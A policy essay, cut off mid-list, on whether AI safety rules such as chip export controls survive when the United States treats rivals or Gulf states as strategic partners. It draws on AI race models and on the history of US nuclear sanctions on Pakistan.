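# What happens to AI safety rules when a rival is treated as a strategic partner

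## What it means to relax a safety rule for a partner

Governments restrict technologies that could do great harm if they spread widely or if their makers are careless. They require licenses to export reactor parts and advanced computer chips, and they require companies to test dangerous products before selling them. These restrictions rarely apply equally to all countries or stay the same. A government that has shut a country out of a technology may later want to use that country's territory, money or votes against a more threatening rival, and its own rule then becomes an obstacle.

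In a recent example from AI, the United States barred sales of its best AI chips to China, then extended the restrictions to other countries, including some in the Middle East, partly because it worried that chips sold there would end up with the Chinese military. But the Gulf monarchies had capital and energy that American companies wanted, and a sale on the right terms could draw them away from Chinese suppliers. According to Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), the Biden administration approved a large deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates. G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed equipment made by the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

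Security competition is rivalry in which each state treats the other's gains in power as a threat to itself. The general question is whether safety rules survive this competition once a government begins to treat an outsider or a competitor as a partner and, if officials relax a rule, what determines whether it is ever restored.

### Partners, allies and calmer rivals

A strategic partner is a state that a government decides to favour because its cooperation serves a wider security aim. An ally has a standing commitment, usually a treaty of mutual defence. The two groups overlap. Winter-Levy, who interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries, describes a small club to which advocates of tight control would send advanced AI, made up of the English-speaking intelligence partners, treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. He places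 India, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Türkiye outside it, as states with weaker alignment and more transactional foreign policies. Türkiye belongs to NATO, so a treaty alone does not determine how far Washington trusts a government with a given technology.

Calmer relations with a rival do not make it a partner. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction. China was still not a partner, because Washington was not favouring it in return for help against a third state. The distinction is not always clear, though. At the same summit the two leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon,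 and Trump urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum. If Washington had loosened a technology control to get that kind of help, China would have been a partner for that purpose and a rival for others, much as it was when the United States worked with it against the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

Governments also relax rules to make money. When Trump announced that he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China, he stressed that 25 per cent would go to the United States, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. That looks like a commercial bargain with a rival, which needs a different explanation from a concession to a partner.

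### Three kinds of rule

A transfer rule restricts who may receive a technology. The standard AI example is the American chip controls of 7 October 2022. According to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, they target China's access to the high-end semiconductors and related equipment that developers use to train the most capable models.

A conduct rule restricts what a state's own developers or armed forces may do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess those risks, test the models against hostile use and report serious incidents.

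A shared rule is a restriction or duty that two rivals both accept. Few such rules exist for AI. The closest is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to establish in September 2026, but the wording quoted by The Korea Times only creates a line of communication and doesn't require either side to use it.

The three kinds of rule face different pressures. A partner wants goods, so it pushes mainly for looser transfer rules. Fear of the rival is a greater threat to conduct rules, since a government may decide it has no time for testing. A shared rule depends on the rival's consent from the start.

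### Whether a chip control is a safety rule

People who defend chip controls as a safety measure rely on an indirect effect, because the controls do not require anyone to test a model, secure it or report an accident. In Winter-Levy's account, training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so whoever controls the chips limits how many actors can build one. With fewer actors, there is less pressure to cut corners and more room for testing. A race between two powers would leave more room than a race among four or five.

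Anthropic, an American AI developer, makes this case most fully in its paper *2028* (2026). It argues that if Chinese laboratories match American ones, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says tighter chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. According to the paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The paper also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), against 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures are evidence that some Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but not that withholding chips makes anyone's models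 safer. Anthropic also competes with these Chinese companies.

How the leader uses the lead matters most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in an interview that if the United States is two years ahead, perhaps it can spend six months of that making its own systems safe, though he granted that the plan might prove futile. An export control does not require the leader to do this. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was asking for compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development, with "holding the line on export controls" as a companion measure. On that account, the transfer rule provides time for the conduct rules to make AI systems safer.

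Zilan Qian takes the opposite view in the post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to a reply titled *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian thinks Americans who treat export controls as AI safety damage that cause in China, where people take "safety" to mean containment. The reply concedes that controls create winners and losers, and that their supporters include China hawks and protectionists with no interest in preventing accidents. But it maintains that powerful AI is less dangerous when fewer actors have it. By analogy with nuclear weapons, it ranks non-proliferation with safety cooperation as best, non-proliferation alone second, and cooperation alone worst.

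Some evidence supports Qian's worry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first called for slower AI development, in an essay that also backed chip restrictions on China, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Similarly, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an effort to lock in American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works.

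Critics also doubt that the lead will last. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) accept that controls have slowed China but think they only delay its development of very powerful AI, and they warn that a government that believes its survival is at stake may cut corners on safety. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, arguing that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of controls and that scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories to build cheap systems and give them away. Anthropic answers by citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both claims can be true, because a country can fall behind in chips while its models stay close, but the safety argument depends on the models falling behind.

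Transfer rules can also improve safety when a country offers to relax them in exchange for safety commitments. Winter-Levy describes proposals by Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe to release chips to countries that agree to report AI incidents, guard model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) against theft and check who uses their data centres. Such a deal relaxes a transfer rule but creates a conduct rule in the partner's territory. Loosening a chip control therefore always weakens a transfer rule, but its effect on safety depends on what the seller does with its lead and what the buyer promised.

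### Five ways to relax a rule, and who can undo them

Repeal removes a rule. A waiver keeps the rule in law but sets it aside for a named country or transaction, under a power that the law itself grants. An exemption is a standing exception for a country. Many waivers lapse unless the president renews them, whereas an exemption lasts until someone acts to end it.

Officials can also keep a rule's wording but change how they interpret it. For instance, a president might certify that a country has not crossed a line set by statute, although the evidence suggests it has. Finally, officials can stop enforcing a rule, which lets them revive it later without writing a new one. Accounts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have extended chip limits to countries around the world, show how easily people confuse this with repeal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the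 best bargaining chip* (2026) says Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025, while a former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it.

How hard a relaxation is to undo depends largely on the legal instrument.

| Instrument | Who can relax the rule | Who can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | The agency, usually at the president's direction | The agency, or Congress by statute |
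| Executive order | The president in office | That president or any successor |
| Presidential waiver of a statute | The president, on the statute's conditions | The president, by ending the waiver; Congress, by removing the power |
| Statute | Congress; the president only where the text allows | Congress, with the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers |
| Consensus decision of many states | All members together | All members together |

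Agency rules change fastest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and licenses most American export controls, acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards. This was a transfer rule with an openly stated safety purpose. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on 1 July, reported that the department had already reversed its ban on Fable 5, less than three weeks after imposing it.

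Executive orders are almost as fragile. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Consensus decisions, by contrast, are hard to obtain and harder to take back. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its member states' nuclear export rules, exempted India in 2008, every member had to go along with it. Ending the exemption would also require consensus, so a single member could keep it in place by objecting.

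Congress has looked for ways to check relaxations without legislating each time. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would let Congress block individual chip licences by joint resolution. Roll Call reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the complaint that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the country against China. The check is limited because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so Congress would usually have to overrule the president who wanted to grant the licence.

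### How the annual defence act carries other measures

Codification means writing a rule into statute, so that the executive cannot change it alone. When the US Congress codifies technology controls, it often does so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets policy and authorises spending for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century. The House and the Senate each write a version. Their leaders then negotiate a single text, and the chairs of other committees approve the provisions in their fields. Both chambers vote on the whole package, which the president can sign or veto but cannot edit. A measure that reaches the final text can therefore become law without a separate vote.

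Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. It wrote into statute the limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology and extended them to hypersonic systems, supercomputing and five more countries, as Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains. But negotiators dropped the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

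A year later the politics had shifted. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to put three chip bills into the next act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

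Codifying a safety rule can also make it slow to undo. The former congressman in Townhall voted for the 1998 defence act that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and he now blames it for encouraging foreign firms to build satellites without American parts. Whether or not he is right, Congress did not give the president back the decision on how to control satellite exports until an act signed in January 2013.

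### When a rule has come back

A reversal means that a rule the government relaxed for a country applies to that country again, in the same or an equivalent form. A statute that bars the same goods as a former agency rule is equivalent to it, but a requirement to report sales is not equivalent to a ban on them.

Bills, announcements and halts in trade do not meet this standard for a reversal. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, but the American policy of allowing such sales case by case had not changed. The AI Overwatch Act's bar on Blackwell chips would not be a reversal either, because Washington had never opened those chips to China. The bar would codify an existing restriction and would not by itself restore the older bar on the H200. A reversal must also apply to the country for which the rule was relaxed. If Washington tightened its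 chip rules for China alone, any rules it had relaxed for the Gulf states would stay relaxed.

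## Why rivalry might weaken rules, keep them in force or bring them back

Fear of a rival can lead a government to weaken its conduct rules so it can move faster, and to weaken its transfer rules to win a partner. The same fear also gives it a reason to keep technology from the rival, and can even lead the two rivals to cooperate in keeping that technology from everyone else.

### Giving up oversight for speed

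In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments that follow it believe each month of extra speed in AI development adds more to national security than early oversight could. They therefore plan to win first and regulate once no rival can catch them.

Much of Abiri's evidence is statements by politicians and companies. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would only burden developers. In submissions to the White House that year, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri concedes that the evidence from China is thinner because Beijing debates policy in private. China's July 2023 rules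 on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict limits on content.

Abiri sees the same effect on shared rules. Each power worries that a binding limit will hold it back more than its rival, so international meetings produce statements of principle rather than binding rules. In his reading, the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

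These examples show how opponents of regulation argue. They are weaker evidence that fear of China changed what governments did, since a government that wanted to deregulate anyway could give the same reason.

Abiri argues that the doctrine makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three premises. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Those figures are nearly two years old and measure users' preferences, which may have little to do with military value. His argument that good regulation does little to hold back innovation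 is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

Governments can act on the doctrine even if Abiri is right that it is false. Officials promise to restore oversight once their lead is safe, but if leads in AI vanish within months, as he argues, the condition for restoring it will never be met.

### Leniency toward states whose help a government wants

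Research on nuclear non-proliferation deals more directly with partners. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, because buyers can play one seller off against another. The great powers try to limit these sales and attach safeguards to them. They succeed most often when one power dominates, and less as their rivalry intensifies.

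In *Defending Frenemies* (2019), Taliaferro studies how individual American presidents responded to the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In his account, presidents tend to accommodate a partner's programme when they face an urgent threat in the partner's region and have few other ways to meet it. They apply more pressure when the threat is distant. Opposition in Congress can push them to be tougher than they would like.

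In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), Rabinowitz and Miller re-examine US policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons programmes Washington supposedly tolerated. They find that the United States tried to stop all three programmes. When that failed, it bargained for less, asking these governments not to test a weapon, declare that they had one or pass the technology on. The United States repeatedly relaxed the limits it set for these partners, but it kept setting limits.

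A similar retreat is possible with AI. A government that once refused to sell advanced chips to a country might later agree to sell them if the country promises to guard them. Gheorghe's argument also suggests that Washington should find it easier to keep restricting the best AI chips than it did nuclear technology, while Chinese suppliers cannot match Nvidia. If Washington relaxes its rules anyway, competition from other sellers would be a poor explanation.

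### Why rivals keep some restrictions alive

Rivals can cooperate to keep dangerous technology from third countries. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers colluded during the Cold War to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Both stood to lose influence if more states had the bomb, and each had leverage over its own allies and clients. Both therefore benefited from an agreement that each would restrain its own side, even though they remained enemies.

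In work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting further proliferation. They doubt that the main AI powers have reached that point, because those powers have no common understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

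Collusion of this kind depends on each side controlling its own partners. If Washington makes an exception for a state it wants to win over, Beijing has less reason to refuse one to its own partners. Treating an outsider as a strategic partner can therefore weaken a rule the two rivals had upheld together.

A restriction can also survive simply because the government still fears the country it restricts. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want the United States to deny China AI technology as broadly as possible, without waiting for an agreement. They predict that China would break any AI treaty while American law compelled American companies to obey it. They also want the United States to develop AI as quickly as it can. Fear of China leads them to support a strict transfer rule, oppose shared rules and favor a pace that leaves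 little time for conduct rules.

A restriction that survives for this reason may no longer serve its original purpose. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article critical of American chip controls, traces them to researchers who wanted to limit computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. According to the article, policymakers narrowed this concern to China during 2021 and 2022. If this account is right, officials have less reason to apply the controls strictly to other countries, and they may see little reason to keep them on China if relations improve.

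He also claims that the controls prevent any international safety regime from forming. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, while many chip controls were still in force. That counts against the strongest version of his claim, though the channel requires very little of either side.

### A model of leads, hostility and safety

Partnership can make a competitor less hostile, but it can also help them catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of an AI race to show how these two effects offset each other.

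In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

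Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in four steps:

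1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ.
2. A second team that overtakes will succeed with roughly that probability, so its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when (1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

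The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in first place, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case of known capabilities, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

The table shows what happens when a partnership first reduces hostility and then leads to technology sales.

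| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile competitors | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Hostility falls by half | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Technology sales then halve the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the second row, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake the leader. Its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win, so it has no reason to try. After the sales, the follower can threaten a leader who takes half as many precautions, and the whole benefit of better relations disappears.

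A partnership makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity, but they do not model how sharing affects the lead. A leader with a very large lead can make some sales without becoming less safe. For example, with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes every precaution until sales bring its lead below 0.5.

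Only the follower's enmity matters in the model. If the United States leads and China follows, American safety depends on how much China fears an American victory. A deal that makes the United States feel better about China has no effect in the model unless it also makes China less afraid of an American victory.

American chip sales to a Gulf state far behind both leaders leave the American lead over China unchanged unless the chips reach China or the Gulf state becomes the closest competitor. But the sales might create a new team. When teams have an enmity of 1 and each draws its capability at random between 0 and 0.5, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper gives an average chance of disaster of about 83 per cent with two teams and 87.5 per cent with three. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a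 similar result, in which splitting an industry among more competitors moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

A leader could also share the rewards of AI without sharing the technology. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, in which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profit. If they pledge half the prize to causes that their competitors value as highly as their own success, the effective enmity falls by half. In the example above, safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the leader would keep its lead. But the promise has to be credible, and a company or state that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break it.

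Rivals could also share methods that make AI safer but no more capable. This is hard because sharing complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust, according to Ding's study of nuclear safety assistance, which Hatz summarises.

### What the model leaves out

The numbers in the example are illustrative, because nobody has measured enmity or safety on these scales. The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot change it after watching their competitors, and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, so it cannot represent a government that favours one competitor to defeat another, which is what a strategic partnership usually involves. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs refining on several of these points.

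Later researchers have changed some of these assumptions, and the results do not all agree. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, focus on the cost of disaster. In the original model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse, even when the winner takes everything. Their two states can either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

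- Both states pause because they consider a catastrophe too costly.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Technology sales that bring two states level could therefore push them into a race, while anything that makes them less afraid of coming second makes a pause easier to sustain. This is close to the original result. But the last situation suggests that a large lead may not be enough, since the laggard can treat the leader's caution as an opportunity. The researchers estimated the 15 per cent figure from expert surveys, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

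*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe would be. This follows from assuming that the winner takes everything and that the damage falls on both players in a way that cancels out when each decides whether to move first. Whether fear of disaster can restrain a race therefore depends partly on whether a state believes its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

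*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, rather than choosing only once, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops at some point to let safety research or its competitor catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

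The models also disagree about whether rivals should know how far along the others are. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 75 per cent chance of disaster in that case, compared with about 83 per cent when everyone knows every team's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this result, finding that public information is safer than private information except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a hidden lead before its competitor can respond. That gives rivals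 a reason to adopt shared rules on disclosure even if they do not trust each other.

Two other studies concern the competitor that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, so selling it the means to catch up could remove that restraint. But participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A transfer rule that keeps a rival behind may therefore give the leader time for precautions while making the rival more reckless. The rival's recklessness matters more in practice than in the 2013 model, because a laggard's AI can also cause a disaster. However, an experiment with an idealised game is only modest evidence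 about how governments behave.

### Six conditions that might bring a rule back

These models all describe how much risk competitors take. They do not include legislatures, licences or waivers, so they cannot explain why a government would restore a rule it had relaxed. Six conditions could plausibly make a difference.

| Condition | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The strategic need ends | The rule returns soon after the government stops needing the partner's help | The rule returns while the need is still strong, or stays relaxed long after it has gone |
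| A scandal or shock occurs | The rule returns within months of an accident, a weapons test or an exposed diversion | Similar events pass without a reversal |
| A law restores the rule | The rule returns when a waiver expires, a legal trigger is met or Congress passes a statute | Presidents or Congress keep extending the relaxation |
| Business interests are weak | The rule returns where few companies profit from the relaxed trade | The rule returns over the objections of a large industry |
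| The transfer can be stopped or recovered | The rule returns for goods and services that the partner needs continuously | The rule returns after the partner has already learned what it wanted |
| No other supplier steps in | The rule returns where the seller and its allies control supply | The rule returns although the partner can easily buy elsewhere |

It is easiest to tell that a strategic need has ended when the need was a war or an occupation, but AI competition has no agreed finish. A government that relaxes a rule to stay ahead of China in AI can say every year that the need is as great as before. Officials can also find a new use for a partner after the original reason for relaxing the rule has gone, which would keep the rule relaxed.

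Shocks can strengthen some rules and weaken others. If a partner passes restricted chips to the rival, officials have a reason to tighten the transfer rule. A sudden advance by the rival might lead them to tighten export controls while weakening testing duties. A fair test of how shocks affect rules has to include scandals that embarrassed a government for a few weeks and changed nothing, because there is a risk of remembering only those that produced new laws.

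Whether a relaxed rule is legally restored depends on who has to act. Supporters of the relaxation must act to keep it if a waiver expires automatically, while opponents must act if restoring the rule takes a new statute. Automatic provisions should therefore lead to more reversals, but only when the president no longer wants to use the waiver. A law that restores a rule may depend on the strategic need having ended, in which case neither the law nor the end of the need would be enough alone.

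Business opposition to restoring a rule probably grows with time, because companies sign contracts, hire people and plan products around a market that the government has opened to them. Rules should therefore be easiest to restore in the first months after they are relaxed. But not all companies oppose restrictions. Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act, while Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China. The overall pressure from business therefore depends on the balance between the companies that gain from a restriction and those that lose.

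Whether a transfer can be stopped depends on what was transferred. A company that offers an AI model over the internet can end access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chips that have already left the country are harder to get back, although their owner will eventually want newer ones. Nobody can take back copied model weights or the skills an engineer has learned. In those cases, a government might restore the rule in law with very little effect, or decide that restoring it is no longer worthwhile.

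Restoring export restrictions has more drawbacks when the partner has another supplier, because the partner gets the technology anyway and may move closer to the rival that provides it. But companies that want to export have an interest in exaggerating the danger from foreign suppliers, so it is important to check whether those suppliers actually delivered comparable goods.

### Whether lobbying explains more than strategy

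Governments may relax rules because companies ask them to, rather than to gain an advantage over a rival, as the arguments above assume. Abiri argues that deregulation persists because it serves powerful interests, since technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. If so, rivalry is the public justification for decisions that officials would have made anyway.

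This explanation concerns why governments relax rules, while the condition about weak business interests concerns only how hard a relaxation is to undo. If the explanation is correct, governments would relax rules where companies have the most to gain, including for countries that offer little strategic help. They would act after a lobbying campaign, even if the rival had done nothing new, and would leave the relaxation in place for as long as it remained profitable, even after the strategic need had passed.

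Abiri's evidence shows that companies and politicians used the same arguments about China, but it does not trace a particular decision to a particular request. Companies could have persuaded officials, or they could have chosen the arguments they expected officials to like.

Strategy and lobbying may also affect different parts of a decision. A president might choose a partner for strategic reasons while companies influence which goods the United States sells and how strict the conditions are. Researchers could separate the two influences by looking for cases where they conflict, such as a relaxation of the rules that helps a valuable partner but earns American companies almost nothing, or a profitable export that intelligence agencies and the armed forces oppose.

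## Nuclear sanctions on Pakistan, waived, restored and waived again

Between 1979 and 2001 the United States twice cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme and later resumed it. Both times, it resumed aid when it wanted Pakistan's help in a war in Afghanistan. Because the country and the reason for favouring it stayed much the same, the case is a fairly clean test of what leads a government to restore a rule it has relaxed.

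### The Symington Amendment and the first cut-off

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges that produce reactor fuel, usually enriched to less than 5 per cent, can also produce weapons material at about 90 per cent. In 1976 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that barred economic aid, military aid and military credits to any country that imported or exported enrichment equipment without accepting international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The amendment was an indirect transfer rule that withheld American money and weapons in the hope that countries would value them more than enrichment.

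Congress later passed three more laws of this type, and they differed mainly in how much freedom they left the president.

| Law | What stopped American aid | How the president could avoid a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Trade in enrichment equipment without full inspection | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests and that the country had given reliable assurances it would not build nuclear weapons |
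| Glenn (1977, rewritten in 1994) | Trade in reprocessing technology, or exploding a nuclear device | After a test, delay sanctions for up to 30 days of congressional session |
| Solarz (1985) | Illegal attempts to buy material in the United States for a nuclear explosive | Waive the cut-off for the sake of the "common defense and security" |
| Pressler (1985, Pakistan only) | No yearly certification that Pakistan lacked a nuclear device | Only by certifying, until Congress created a waiver in 1999 |

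By January 1979 American officials knew that Pakistan was working on enrichment. *Mini-PRC Meeting on the Pakistan Nuclear Problem* (Saunders and Pickering, 1979), a briefing paper for a White House meeting, described two problems. One was how to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. The other was the Symington Amendment, which might force Washington to end aid and complicate its position in the "turbulent Persian Gulf region".

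Officials were slow to apply the law. *PRC Meeting March 9 1979*, a State Department official's notes (Rathjens, 1979), records that the director of the CIA told the group Pakistan had clearly triggered the amendment. His colleagues then discussed at length whether the law took effect before the secretary of state made a formal finding, and most favoured signing two pending aid contracts if the lawyers agreed. The administration announced the cut-off four weeks later, on 6 April, citing Pakistan's refusal to open the enrichment plant to inspectors. The newspaper report *Pakistan blasts U.S. after $45M in aid is cut off* quotes a Pakistani official's reply that his country would accept inspection on an "equal, non-discriminatory basis".

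The cut-off did not change Pakistan's course. *Dead End: The Failure of Political Solutions to Pakistan’s Nuclear Ambitions*, a study of American and British policy in 1979, argues that both governments gave up on preventing a Pakistani bomb that year and turned to limiting the damage from one. If that is right, Washington had lowered its aims before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the invasion better explains why it resumed aid than why it stopped expecting to prevent a bomb.

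### How the Soviet invasion reopened the aid programme

Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. Soon afterwards Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, told the secretary of state that the United States would restate its nuclear policy to Pakistan but urge Pakistan to "put the problem aside for solution later". On 8 January 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved seeking legislation to exempt Pakistan from the Symington Amendment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He wrote in the margin that he still preferred some mention of a non-proliferation assurance, though one "not exceeding those we have already gotten". The State Department wanted to offer $400 million over two years, half of it military. Carter refused to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters and wanted to avoid supplying weapons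 that it could use to attack India.

Congress wrote the exception into law under his successor, Ronald Reagan. A new section of the Foreign Assistance Act, dated 29 December 1981, let the president waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan if he judged this to be in the national interest. He no longer needed assurances that Pakistan would not build a bomb. The waiver power was due to expire on 30 September 1987, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. Congress also required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. Reagan's six-year package came to about $3.2 billion, more than two and a half times as much per year as the State Department had proposed in 1980. He also agreed to sell the F-16s.

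### What the president certified and what he knew

The Reagan administration kept asking Pakistan for restraint. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani efforts to buy weapons technology (Wilson Center, *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*). In 1982 and 1984 Reagan set "red lines" on enrichment, reprocessing, assembling or testing a device, and passing on the technology. These were the lesser limits to which Rabinowitz and Miller found the United States had retreated. But officials disagreed over whether to enforce even these, as Burr (2015) documents in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*.

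Congress added its own line in August 1985 with an amendment named after Senator Larry Pressler. It worked as follows:

1. In each fiscal year in which the United States was to send aid or military equipment to Pakistan, the president had to write to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.
2. He had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.
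3. He also had to certify that the proposed aid would significantly reduce the risk that Pakistan would come to possess one.
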